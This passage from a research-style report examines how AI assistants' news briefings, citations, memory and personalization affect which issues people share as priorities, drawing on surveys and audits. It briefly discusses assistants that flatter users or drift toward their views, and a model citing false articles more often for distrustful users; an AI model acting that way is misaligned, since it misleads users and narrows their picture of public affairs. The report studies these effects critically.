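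Those models are now old, and a one-sentence summary is an extreme case of compression. The study also didn't record which interpretation each summary gave, which is what matters for a shared agenda. An assistant that describes the meat as a scandal to everyone distorts their picture of the problem, but they still share that picture. If it instead describes a scandal to one user and a food-labeling study to another, they may disagree about whether there is a problem at all.

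### Delivery and feedback

Pulse delivered its cards in the morning and deleted them after a day unless the user saved them or responded. Users could rate a card or write what they wanted to see the next day. Written feedback can change the selection far more than a click. A reader tired of a war has to ignore many articles before a recommender shows fewer, and popular stories about the war may still get through. With an assistant, the reader can remove the whole subject by asking once. Written requests could also give users more stories in common, if they asked for the main national stories every day.

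Follow-up questions also affect later briefings. If the nurse asks three questions about hospital pay, they become part of the chat history the assistant uses to pick tomorrow's topics. Recommenders have a similar feedback loop, but sharing on social networks partly offsets it. A card in a private chat reaches no one else unless the user shares it or talks about it.

### Who gets news from AI assistants

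All of this affects a small but growing part of the public. According to the Reuters Institute, 10% of people across the markets it surveyed in 2026 used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Use varied a good deal between groups:

| Group | Used AI chatbots for news weekly |
|---|---|
| Everyone surveyed | 10% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 17% |
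| Oldest age group | 5% |
| Extremely interested in news | 19% |
| Not very interested in news | 7% |
| Very left-wing | 16% |
| Very right-wing | 15% |

These figures cover standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini and exclude people who only read the AI summaries in search results. They suggest that any effect on national priorities is still small. If assistants never mentioned the country's leading issue, and this lowered the share of their weekly news users who named it by ten percentage points, the national figure would fall by one point. If only those who rely mainly on AI were affected, it would fall by a tenth of a point. Heavy news users are also likely to hear about the issue elsewhere.

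Among these people, the most common use was asking a follow-up question about the news (42% of users), which ranked first in 33 of 45 markets. About a third used chatbots to get the latest news (35%), to summarize it (34%) or to judge whether a source was reliable (33%), and 30% used them to make news easier to understand. Since only 10% of people use chatbots for news in a typical week, the 35% who get the latest news this way are about one person in thirty. This use is more common in some places, and it ranked first in Taiwan and South Korea, where many people are used to news aggregators.

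Younger users are more likely to have assistants explain the news. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covered six countries, 48% of AI news users aged 18 to 24 had used AI to make a story easier to understand, compared with 27% of those aged 55 and over. In the same survey, 54% of AI news users had asked for the latest news, though this proportion depends heavily on the countries surveyed and the questions asked.

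In 2026, 44% of people who used AI chatbots trusted news from them, compared with 17% of people who didn't use them and 20% of the public overall. Agenda setting tends to be stronger when people trust the source, so the public average probably understates how open users are to influence. Even so, about half of Americans who got news from chatbots told the Pew Research Center that they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate, and a third said they found it hard to tell what was true.

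### How many users click through

Readers who click through from a summary can recover some of what it left out, because the link takes them to the full article and often to a page with other headlines. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of people in 27 markets always or often clicked through from AI chatbots to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media.

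The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of them used chatbots for news. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of chatbot news users who click, which is about 44%, or between 37% and 53% allowing for rounding. The gap between chatbots and search therefore mostly reflects how few people use chatbots for news. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a figure of one in four, but as a share of ChatGPT users. All these figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how often they check a source.

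Chatbot users who click links are less likely than search users to say they want more detail (51% against 59%) and more likely to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. If an answer looks complete and trustworthy, they may therefore have little reason to click, and they would see only the assistant's choice of emphasis.

### News avoiders and the demand for personal news

Personal summaries might also enlarge the common core by reaching people who don't follow the news at all. An assistant can explain a story in simple words, answer questions and leave out whatever the user finds distressing, but so far there is little sign that this attracts such people. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* reports a survey of 1,461 Germans just before the European elections of June 2024. Of the 608 who used generative AI, 63.5% never used it for political information. On a scale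 of such use from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), people who followed little news averaged 1.31 and everyone else averaged 1.75. People who often avoided news on purpose used AI for political information about as much as others did.

Heavy users of AI for news regularly or occasionally used an average of 4.5 of six types of journalistic source, such as television and newspapers, while other AI users used 3.0. This is evidence against the fear that assistants were replacing journalism, at least in 2024, though a single survey can't show whether the same people later cut back on those sources.

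Demand for more personalization is also modest. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, fewer than 30% of people were interested in any one way of using AI to adapt news to them. Summaries and translations were the most popular, ahead of customized home pages and alerts. Close to half were comfortable with automatic selection of news, fewer than for weather or music. Some feared missing important stories, and a 76-year-old British woman wanted "a general overview rather than only specific pre-selected areas of knowledge." People who often avoid news were even less interested in personalization, although those who avoid it because they find it hard to understand were more interested than other avoiders, especially in having articles rewritten at a different reading level.

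The German researchers think having to ask is a large part of the obstacle. People with little interest in politics rarely request news about it, and they may not know enough to frame a question. Scheduled briefings, which became available after that survey, remove the need to ask each day. But a briefing built from someone's chats, emails and stated interests is based on little political material if that person never mentions politics. Unless the assistant adds major stories regardless of the user's record, the people who hear least about public affairs today will probably hear little about them from their briefings.

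## Concentration of sources and stories in AI news answers

Memory and personal instructions can make two people's AI news briefings differ. But both briefings may well depend on the same language model, search index and agreements between an AI company and publishers, as may those of millions of other people. These shared parts could make the briefings more alike than their personalization suggests. Researchers have looked for this similarity mainly by counting the outlets that AI tools cite. They know much less about whether the tools give people the same stories.

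### The outlets that AI tools cite

In October and November 2025, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews with all personalization turned off. Another AI model generated the queries, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*). The researchers analyzed more than 2,500 links in the text of the answers. On average, a tool's most-cited outlet received 34% of its citations of journalism. On ChatGPT that outlet was *The Guardian*, which appeared in 58% of answers (IPPR, 2026, *Revealed*). *The Telegraph* appeared in 4%, *The Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none.

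Nielsen, in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, used these results to calculate a concentration index for each tool, the sum of squared citation shares on a scale up to 10,000. One dominant outlet can produce a high score. The BBC's 41% share of the news links in AI Overviews alone adds 1,681 (41²) to the index, and economists call a market highly concentrated at about 2,000. Nielsen found all four tools far more concentrated than the ways Britons reached online news in 2017, which were direct visits, search engines, news aggregators and social media. Direct visits were the most concentrated of these. A French study with a somewhat different method also found concentration around 2,000.

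As Nielsen points out, the two sets of data differ. Most of the 2017 figures come from tracking what people visited, while the AI figures come from prompts that researchers submitted. Each prompt counts equally, regardless of how many people would ask such a question, and a link in an answer doesn't mean anyone visited the source. The comparison also spans more than eight years in which other news habits changed. The gap is large enough that these differences probably don't explain all of it, but it doesn't measure how much narrower Britons' news has become.

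Questions from real users give a more varied picture. On the website AI Search Arena, people type in a question, see answers from two AI models and pick the better one. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analyzed 366,087 citations from about 24,000 conversations there between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the citations were to news outlets, and they divided as follows:

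| Company | Most-cited news site | Share of news citations going to the top 20 sites | News sites cited at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | reuters.com (22.8%) | 67.3% | 707 |
| Google | indiatimes.com (4.3%) | 31.9% | 881 |
| Perplexity | bbc.com (3.2%) | 28.5% | 1,430 |

Squaring and adding the shares that Yang lists gives a concentration index of about 800 for OpenAI's models and at most about 125 for those of Google and Perplexity, all far below Nielsen's threshold. This is probably because Arena users live in many countries and asked mostly about subjects like technology and entertainment, whereas IPPR asked only about British news. Concentration therefore depends heavily on the questions asked, and questions about one country's news matter most for a national agenda.

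Yang also scored how similar each pair of models was in the news sites they cited, from 0 (no sites in common) to 1 (the same sites in the same proportions). Pairs from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. A user who switches from one company's assistant to another's therefore gets a largely different set of outlets. These differences lower concentration across the public as a whole. If Britons divided their use equally among the four tools that IPPR tested, the BBC's share of all news citations would be about 18%, less than half its share in AI Overviews.

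Users don't seem to push companies toward particular outlets. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found that users had no significant preference for answers with higher-quality sources or sources of a particular political leaning. Sites shared mainly by Republicans received about 1% or less of the news citations from each company's models, and most of the rest went to sites in the center.

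AI tools may give people in small countries another country's news. Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, repeatedly put 84 questions to ChatGPT and Perplexity in German and French and collected 5,313 citations. For questions about Switzerland, Swiss media were the most common type of source, with a fairly diverse mix of public broadcaster, subscription newspapers and tabloids. But when the tools were asked for the most important news without a country being named, Swiss media made up less than 5% of each tool's citations. ChatGPT relied largely on British and American sources, even though the researchers used Swiss internet addresses. Perplexity mostly cited German sources for questions in German and French sources for questions in French. Perplexity could thus give a German speaker in Zurich Germany's news agenda and a French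 speaker in Geneva France's, with little Swiss news for either.

### Why the BBC is missing from ChatGPT

The BBC is the most widely used and trusted news outlet in Britain, yet its prominence in IPPR's test ranged from zero to first place:

| Tool | BBC's share of news citations | Most-cited outlet | Terms on which the tool could use BBC material |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | *The Guardian* (27%) | The BBC blocked OpenAI's crawler |
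| Gemini | 0% | *The Guardian* (37%) | Publishers could refuse without losing visibility in search |
| Perplexity | 31% | BBC | The BBC blocked Perplexity's crawler, but its material still appeared |
| AI Overviews | 41% | BBC | Publishers could not refuse without losing visibility in search |

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Publishers can list the crawlers they don't want in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it. OpenAI appears to have respected the BBC's wishes. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, accused Perplexity of using disguised crawlers to get around such restrictions. Perplexity says it respects them and has updated its contracts with outside crawler companies to require the same.

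The most telling comparison is between two Google products. Gemini never cited the BBC, while AI Overviews cited it more than any other outlet. The products differ in other ways, and Google produced an overview for only 61 of the 100 queries, but a gap between 0% and 41% is hard to explain except by the terms on which each product could use the BBC's pages. In January 2026, Britain's competition authority proposed that publishers should be able to opt out of AI Overviews separately, and Google said it was exploring such a control.

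Blocks had similar effects in Switzerland. Vogler and colleagues found two citations of the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, which blocked both chatbots' crawlers, and one of *Le Temps*, although both newspapers rate very highly for quality. Outlets that blocked nothing, such as the public broadcaster SRF and the tabloid *Blick*, ranked near the top. But the *Aargauer Zeitung* was among ChatGPT's most-cited Swiss outlets despite a full block. The researchers think this is because chatbots look up current events through search engines, which publishers usually don't block, and pick up headlines and short extracts from the results. ChatGPT searches through Bing and Perplexity through Google.

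Search ranking is thus a separate cause of concentration. An outlet that ranks low in Bing has little chance of reaching ChatGPT users, whatever its robots.txt file contains, and other companies that use the same index get the same ranking.

Licensing is harder to separate from the other causes. OpenAI pays *The Guardian* to use its journalism in short summaries and extracts, which may help explain the newspaper's lead on ChatGPT. But *The Guardian* also led on Gemini, which its deal with OpenAI can't explain. Free access to its website may matter as much. Chatbots also draw on outlets without licensing deals. Bridgman and Owen (2026) report in *AI News Audit* that no Canadian news organization had a deal comparable to those in the United States and Britain, and that the largest publishers were suing instead. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 recent Canadian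 articles with web search turned on, 52% of responses still linked to a Canadian news site.

Bridgman and Owen also tested what the models had absorbed in training. They turned off web search and gave each model short descriptions of 2,267 Canadian news stories. For stories from before the end of a model's training, 74% of responses showed at least some knowledge of the event. For later stories, the share of accurate responses fell to about a tenth or less, so the knowledge very probably came from the training data. Of the responses that showed knowledge, 92% named no source. Studies that count citations miss this influence of training data, which can supply the background that an assistant uses to explain today's news.

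### One outlet, many stories

AI answers that cite the same outlet can still report different news. IPPR's researchers chose the subjects of their 100 queries, so their test could not show which subjects ChatGPT would have selected on its own.

Different outlets can also supply the same story. A Briton who asks ChatGPT about a national budget won't see the BBC's report but will probably see one from Reuters or *The Guardian* on the same vote. In the Canadian audit, the models covered paywalled articles about as often as free ones (64% against 70%), usually because they found the same story elsewhere. A publisher that blocks an AI company is therefore more likely to keep its name out of the answer than to keep the event out. But if only one newsroom has investigated a hospital, and it blocks crawlers, the assistant may have nothing to report until another outlet follows up.

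Citation counts can understate how similar the sources are, because many outlets publish reports from the same news agencies. Reuters and the Associated Press together received 35% of OpenAI's news citations in Yang's data, but an answer that links to three newspapers may also rest on a single agency story.

An experiment at the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei provides more direct evidence on stories. Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, trained a language model on about 20 million reading sessions from January 2023. Unlike an ordinary recommender, this model took a headline and wrote out the one a reader would open next. For 193,815 starting headlines, the readers' most common next choices included 101,026 different headlines, but the model produced only 20,689. It gave the same garbled version of a popular headline about whether our decisions are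 really our own for 25,840 starting headlines (about 13%), including one on travel in China and one on job losses at Twitter.

Ishihara traces this to memorization. The more often a headline occurred in the reading records, the more exactly the model tended to reproduce it, and the headlines it reproduced most exactly came up in response to more prompts. The correlations were moderate, between about .2 and .3. Removing repeated headlines from the training data nearly doubled the variety of the output but cut correct predictions from 2,461 to 81. It also shrank the data to about a hundredth of its size, which could account for much of the change.

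The experiment probably overstates how repetitive a real assistant would be, because the model was small, always gave its single most likely answer, and could not search for current articles. But it does show one way language models can make news more alike, regardless of editors' judgment or today's events. A headline that many people clicked on last month could keep reaching new readers because the model has memorized it. People would then have a story in common, but it might not tell them anything about the country's current problems.

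Before the 2024 European and American elections, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, sent automated users to four search engines and two chatbots, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, and recorded issues as well as outlets and parties. Some of the American queries were direct requests for the most important election issues. On Google, 83% of the results that mentioned issues favored topics that mattered more to Republican voters. Without the economy, which almost everyone cared about, the figure was still 62%. The issues listed by Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo were more balanced. In Europe, all four search engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political family.

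Copilot, which could search the web, listed much the same mix of issues as Bing. This fits the view that an assistant takes its agenda from its search engine. ChatGPT, tested in a version without web access, mentioned issues that mainly interest Republicans almost twice as often as issues that mainly interest Democrats. The two assistants gave only 77 American answers, and both have changed a great deal since. The results also show why an outlet's politics are a poor guide to which issues it covers. Audits of Google search have often found that it shows more left-leaning outlets, but these outlets can report at length on immigration or inflation.

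If each assistant has its own typical agenda, the public could split according to which assistant people use. Suppose there are four assistants, each with a different lead story that it shows to all its users. If each assistant had a quarter of the public, two random users would see the same lead story 25% of the time. If one assistant had 70% of the users and the others 10% each, the chance would be 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 52%. The overlap between people's agendas would then depend more on how concentrated the assistant market is than on how concentrated the assistants' cited sources are.

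### A shared factual baseline

Some writers hope that this sameness could repair some of the damage they blame on social media. The American journalist Dylan Matthews made this argument in early 2026 in *Pro-social media*, which distinguishes technologies that push people's pictures of reality apart, such as the printing press and social media, from those that bring them together, such as network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the American televisions in use at dinnertime were tuned to one of three newscasts. Matthews groups language models with network television because companies train them on very similar material and, until users add context, the models "behave basically the same way for everyone." Matthews's main example is that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's own company, contradicted Musk's account of a fatal shooting by an immigration agent in Minneapolis.

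The British philosopher Dan Williams describes language models as a "technocratising force" that moves influence back from the crowd to experts (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) combines the two arguments and adds evidence. In a study of more than 1.6 million fact-checking requests on X, Grok and Perplexity agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a small share. Grok also agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with one another, but only in the version available to developers, not the one on X. The article also argues that there is an economic reason to expect accuracy, because law firms and banks won't pay for a model that gets facts wrong, and it is hard to build one that is careful with facts for them but tells other users what they want to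 hear.

The psychologists William Brady and Eli Finkel draw the opposite conclusion from companies' incentives. Companies can also profit by telling people what they like to hear, and Brady and Finkel (2026) call persuasive technology with that incentive "a more potent version" of social media's problems. Matthews shares some of this worry. Assistants that flatter users may drift toward each user's own view over time, and the prediction of convergence fits best when someone asks a question with little context. An assistant with memory has more context even when the user doesn't provide it. The question in the title of *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* was still unsettled in November 2026, when Kotran (2026) could only answer it with "Definitely maybe."

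Even if the argument is right about facts, it offers little evidence about which issues people will consider important. In a fact-check, the user chooses the question. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* lists some questions that people asked Grok on a single day: whether air-conditioning firms charge huge markups on refrigerant, whether Bill Gates and the British prime minister were trying to abolish livestock, and whether a basketball player's reported comments were genuine. Everyone who asked about livestock could get the same correct answer and still share no concern with the person who asked about refrigerant. The network newscasts that Matthews compares with chatbots gave viewers the questions as well as the answers. An assistant does this only when it, rather than the user, chooses the subjects.

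### A few companies as editors

If assistants did give everyone the same leading issues, the companies that run them would hold much of the power that editors once had. Roa Powell, who led IPPR's research, objects that "a handful of tech companies" already control the main entry point to news. IPPR's *AI's got news for you* describes their decisions about sources as "invisible editorial choices." There were also few television networks, but anyone, including rival journalists and politicians with a complaint, could watch the evening news and see what each network had put first. People receive AI answers in private, and the sources behind them can change overnight.

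A shared agenda can also be bad. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired correspondent Howard K. Smith for siding with the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the South. Vox warns that a government could make the main AI platforms support its version of events, or that assistants could make experts' honest mistakes harder to notice. These dangers grow as AI news answers become more alike, and the hopeful argument depends on that similarity.

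This power is limited for now because competing tools cite different outlets and very few people rely mainly on AI for news. If use grows, a company whose assistant leaned toward one issue could change how the country ranks its problems, even if the assistant influenced each user only slightly.

### Lost traffic and the supply of news

Assistants depend on newsrooms for news, but they can reduce the income that pays for reporting. People who see an AI Overview on Google are about half as likely to click on news links, according to IPPR, and publishers expect to lose 43% of their search traffic over three years. A newspaper that gets 40% of its visits from search would lose about 17% of all its visits, along with some advertising and some chances to sell subscriptions. The publishers' forecast may be too gloomy, because they are seeking payment from AI companies.

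The Canadian audit suggests why people don't click. With web search on, 54% of ChatGPT's responses and 81% of Gemini's covered enough of an article's distinctive reporting to reduce the need to read it. Only 28% of responses named a Canadian source in the text, so readers would often have to open the links to learn whose work they were reading. When Bridgman and Owen asked for sources directly, the models named them in 74% to 97% of cases, so leaving the names out is the companies' choice rather than a technical limit. Bridgman and Owen used AI to help judge the responses and did not observe real readers.

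The remaining visits may go to fewer outlets. Nielsen notes that AI tools send publishers less traffic than older platforms do, and that the concentration of citations suggests most of it goes to a few of them. Licensing money could make up for some of the loss, but IPPR warns that small and local publishers are less likely to get deals. Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a policy brief, warns that AI summaries in search threaten the diversity of news as well as its funding. Publishers that block crawlers may disappear from the answers, but if they allow crawlers, people may read the answer instead of visiting their sites.

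Issues often reach the national agenda through reporting that few people read at first. For example, a local newspaper might find that a water company has been hiding contamination, larger outlets follow, and water quality becomes a national concern. If the newspaper can no longer afford the reporter, the story is missing from AI answers, television news and front pages, so even people who have never used an AI assistant would not hear of the problem or name it as a concern.

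## How much AI news answers change from user to user

Two people who use the same assistant share its language model, search index and publishers, but they can still get different news. They may ask different questions or mention different things about themselves, or the assistant may have stored or inferred different things about them from earlier conversations. Suppose one Norwegian voter asks an assistant what the main issues in the election are. Another asks the same thing and adds, "I work on a fishing boat." A third told the assistant about the same kind of job in March, asks only the question in September, and may not realize that the assistant still has that detail.

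Users decide what to ask and what to say about themselves. They have less control over memory. Among the entries that Dash and colleagues examined, ChatGPT had created nearly all without an explicit request. People who ask plain questions may therefore get much the same news as each other today but different news once their assistants have stored more about them, even if they never change how they ask.

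### The user's question as a filter

People can ask a specific question only about an issue they have already heard of. In agenda setting, coverage of an issue leads to public concern, but with a chatbot the concern often comes first. Suppose 5% of a country has heard that a chemical is leaking into its rivers, and one in five of those people asks an assistant about it. The answers reach 1% of the country, all of whom already knew about the leak. They may become more worried, but the 95% who hadn't heard of the leak still don't know about it. A front-page story would have reached many people who would never have thought to ask.

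The filter also makes surveys harder to interpret. Bennett and Iyengar identified this difficulty with viewers who pick a channel to suit their existing concerns. It is worse with chatbots, because users choose the subject of each answer, not just the channel.

Some new issues do reach users. Someone who asks why rents are rising may read about interest rates, immigration and building rules, and begin to worry about one of them. A scheduled briefing could also tell people about the river before they have heard of it. But if the briefing relies mainly on the user's record, their news is limited by what they told the assistant in past months instead of by what they think to ask today.

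Experiments that assign topics remove this filter. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a British trial in which participants researched two randomly assigned topics, with two others as a comparison. Chatbots raised political knowledge about as much as internet searches did. The trial is good evidence that people learn from chatbots, but it doesn't show whether they would have come across those topics on their own.

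### The 2025 Norwegian election

Stefan Geiß of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology tested how adding personal details to a query affects chatbots' answers. Geiß compared the issues, candidates and parties that chatbots emphasized during Norway's 2025 election campaign with those emphasized by search engines and news websites. For conventional queries, all three gave very similar emphasis to issues and candidates, probably because chatbots rely on search engines for current events. Voters who asked conventional questions therefore got roughly the agenda that Norwegian editors had set.

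The main difference was that news media concentrated on the large parties, while chatbots gave all the major parties roughly equal attention. This does not seem to have done much to bring forward the issues that small parties often campaign on and larger ones neglect, since the chatbots' emphasis on issues still matched the news.

When queries included personal information, such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots shifted their focus significantly and emphasized issues and parties specific to each query. A teacher might read mainly about schools and a farmer about subsidies, and their answers might feature different parties. Both answers could be accurate and useful, but the two voters would read about fewer of the same issues and parties.

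Geiß also surveyed a small number of voters and concluded that chatbots had little effect on the campaign. Few voters used them to learn about it, and those who did mostly asked conventional questions, which produced answers that emphasized much the same issues as the news. Geiß still sees a risk of "self-reinforcing spirals of partisan selectivity." Someone who mentions an ideology gets issues and parties that fit it and may then ask about those, which prompts more answers of the same kind. The study found the first step of such a spiral but did not follow voters through one.

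The Norwegian study rightly measured which issues the answers emphasized, but it did not test whether voters who read them came to think those issues were important. The survey is only partly reassuring, because it shows only what people typed. If an assistant already has information about a user's occupation and politics, a conventional query might produce the kind of answer that Geiß got only by adding those details.

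American chatbots were also "sensitive to steering" during the 2024 presidential campaign, according to Kulp (2025) in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*. Hagar, whose own experiment on memory appears below, says that including a user's demographic information in the prompt was enough to change the responses.

### Inferring a user's politics

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT would infer a user's politics and adjust its answers. The researchers invented a Republican and a Democratic user, each defined by four opinions, on gun rights, abortion, vaccination, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. They never told ChatGPT which party either user supported. They set up each user in two ways. In one, they entered the opinions as custom instructions, which ChatGPT applies to every conversation.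 In the other, they discussed the opinions with ChatGPT until it saved them to memory. They then asked ChatGPT eight questions in each of these four setups and in a neutral account with no custom instructions or saved memories.

The researchers had difficulty getting some opinions into ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT saved support for DEI programs and for gun control at the first attempt, right after it had saved a discussion of abortion. But it still hadn't saved the Republican user's opposition to DEI programs after 20 prompts, and saved it only when the researchers explicitly told it to remember. These were single accounts using a 2025 version of ChatGPT, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, it shows that two people who express their views equally often can end up with very different records in its memory.

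For one of their questions, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked ChatGPT on two different days for three news articles from March 2025. Across the 30 items they collected, they found no relationship between a user's politics and the subjects ChatGPT chose. The same version of a user got mostly different news on the two days. News answers can therefore differ by chance, without any personalization, so researchers have to measure this variation before attributing a difference to memory.

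Another question asked for the three biggest problems in the world, which is close to the question pollsters use to measure the public agenda. The answers were:

| Version | First problem | Second problem | Third problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Climate and environment | Inequality | Conflict |
| Democratic, memory | Climate and environment | Inequality and poverty | Conflict |
| Republican, memory | Conflict | Economic inequality | Environment |
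| Democratic, custom instructions | Climate | Inequality | Authoritarianism and democratic decline |
| Republican, custom instructions | Geopolitical conflict | Economic inequality and instability | Technological disruption and misinformation |

The two users with memories got the same three problems in a different order. With custom instructions, they shared only one of three problems, inequality. However, each row comes from a single answer. When the researchers compared the words in these answers, the two Republican answers had a Jaccard overlap of .24, compared with .29 for the Republican and Democratic answers with memories. If politics were the main cause of the differences, the two Republican answers should have been more alike.

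The strongest sign that ChatGPT inferred the users' politics came from a question about how to improve America. Under custom instructions, ChatGPT recommended physical barriers at the border and a merit-based immigration system to the Republican user, although none of the four opinions concerned immigration. It recommended electoral reform and clean energy to the Democratic user, who had mentioned neither. An assistant that works this way could introduce people to problems that others with their politics already worry about. Members of each party might then share more priorities with each other and fewer with the other party.

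The study measured the issues and wording in ChatGPT's answers, but the evidence on wording is weaker. Three of six headlines about the end of the Gaza ceasefire named Israel as having broken it. Two of those came from the Democratic user's memory version and one from the neutral account. The other three came from the two Republican versions and the neutral account. Six headlines are too few to rule out chance.

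### One sentence of memory

A larger experiment varied only the memory. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduced TRACE, an open framework for auditing AI agents. Hagar used it to ask six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections. For each question, every model saw the same ten search results: three articles each from left-leaning, center and right-leaning publishers, and one result containing a false claim or conspiracy theory. Just before the question, Hagar inserted either one of nine short memories or no memory. Hagar ran each combination ten times, producing 3,000 answers.

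The memories had these average effects across the six models:

| Memory about the user | Effect compared with no memory |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a particular publisher | That publisher appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often |
| Identifies as a Republican | The first three citations shifted right by 0.125 on a scale from –1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning) |
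| Identifies as a Democrat | Smaller leftward shift, not statistically significant |
| Works as a college professor or real estate broker | No significant shift |
| Distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the midterms | Rightward shift of 0.123, and 6.3 percentage points more answers citing the false or conspiratorial article |
| Keeps a houseplant on their desk | No detectable effect |

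The shift for Republicans equals swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. That is modest compared with the effect of naming a publisher in the memory. GPT-6.1 Sol put a right-leaning publisher among its first three citations in 24% of answers without a memory and in 78% when the memory recorded that the user liked that publisher. The effect on citations of false articles varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited them in 54% of answers to users who distrusted the media, up from 24%, while OpenAI's three models never cited them. A citation isn't necessarily an endorsement, since an answer may link to a false claim to correct it.

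The results for occupation need not conflict with those from Norway, where mentioning an occupation changed which issues and parties the chatbots emphasized, because Hagar measured sources rather than issues. An answer written for a professor could focus on university funding and still cite the same mix of publishers as answers for other users. In Norway, the occupation was also part of the question, which gave the chatbots a clear reason to use it.

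Because the questions and search results were fixed, memory could affect only which articles the models cited. Memory could have a larger effect in an ordinary assistant, which can also use it to decide what to search for. But the effect could also be smaller, because each memory in the experiment was a single sentence placed right before the question, and in a commercial assistant that sentence may be one of dozens.

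### Real users compared with simulated ones

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, measured how much answers vary among real users. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and send back the answers. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants, and four came from standard tests of knowledge and ethics. They then ran the same prompts repeatedly on the underlying models, without any user history.

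On all nine subjects, the models' recommendations varied more in real users' accounts than in tests without a user history. When asked for companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without a user history but only 35% of the time in real accounts. The chance that two users would both see Tesla was therefore about 12% instead of 86%. If news stories varied as much as company names, a story that appeared in nearly every answer in a researcher's test could be missing from most people's answers.

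News answers may vary less, because a major event dominates search results more than any company dominates a list of recommendations, and because the Norwegian chatbots stayed close to the news when users asked ordinary questions. Chat products may also differ from the bare models for reasons unrelated to personalization, such as the companies' hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues measured recommendations and test answers, not news issues, and they tested two small models that newer ones have since surpassed.

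When Wang and colleagues gave the models short written profiles, the recommendations tended to vary more than they did among real people. When they used samples of other people's chat histories, the recommendations varied too little. Audits that describe an invented user in a few sentences may therefore exaggerate how much real users' answers differ.

### Agreement among Google Assistant users

All these experiments examined answers. For *Hey Google, What is in the News?*, Valeria Resendez and three colleagues at the University of Amsterdam instead asked people about their priorities. They grouped the 352 people in their week-long Dutch survey of October 2021 by main news source. Google Assistant, which answers spoken requests, was the main source for 112 people, Facebook for 126, and the website of the public broadcaster NOS for 114.

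Each day, participants listed the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important issues in the news. The researchers coded each answer both as a broad topic and as a specific event. For example, they coded "Ajax" as sports and as an Ajax football match. They then checked whether each answer was among that day's top five, either for all participants or for the person's own group. This made eight tests, one for each combination of question, level of detail and comparison group.

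Resendez and colleagues expected NOS users to agree most, Google Assistant users somewhat less and Facebook users least, because a few editors choose what NOS users see, while Facebook draws on each person's friends and interests. Instead, Google Assistant users agreed least in six of the eight tests, and Facebook and NOS users did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that Facebook may spread popular stories widely as well as personalizing the feed, which fits the later evidence that recommenders rely heavily on popularity.

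Google Assistant users agreed less even when the researchers compared them only with one another, so they were not simply following a shared agenda that differed from everyone else's. One would expect this pattern if the assistant gave each of them different news.

But participants had chosen their own news source, and people who got most of their news from a voice assistant in 2021 were unusual enough that the researchers had trouble finding them. Such people may already have had less common interests or paid less attention to national affairs. The analysis controlled for age, gender, education, political interest and political orientation, but not for differences the survey hadn't measured. Age clearly mattered, since older participants agreed more in seven of the eight tests. Many participants probably also used other news sources, which would make it harder to attribute their priorities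 to one source.

Google Assistant, the product in the study, was also very different from today's assistants. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and Google Assistant chose outlets and snippets of their news without writing a summary. According to Resendez and colleagues, most people let it choose the sources based on information such as their location and language, so it had much less to personalize with than an assistant that has months of conversations. How much participants had customized their channel did not predict agreement either, so the study provides no direct evidence that personalization caused the gap.

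The Dutch study measured people's own priorities, the outcome that matters most here, but without random assignment. To learn more, the researchers recommended giving an assistant to different types of people and asking them to use it.

### Randomized experiments with people

The largest randomized test of AI news answers found that they increased the amount of information readers had in common. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports a 38-day experiment with 37,561 readers of *The Washington Post*, conducted before the newspaper publicly launched Ask The Post AI, a tool that answers a reader's query with a summary of several articles. Readers with and without AI answers drew on the same archive, but those with AI answers each consumed 69% more shared information. Most of the increase came from the answers themselves.

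This counts against the idea that AI answers necessarily shrink the common core. But part of the increase may come from summaries covering more ground. If there are 20 equally popular topics and two readers each read about one, they share an average of 0.05 topics. If each reads a summary that covers three, they share 0.45, even though their interests are no closer. The experiment tested adding AI answers rather than personalizing them, and all the material came from a single newsroom. It measured which information people consumed but not which problems they thought important.

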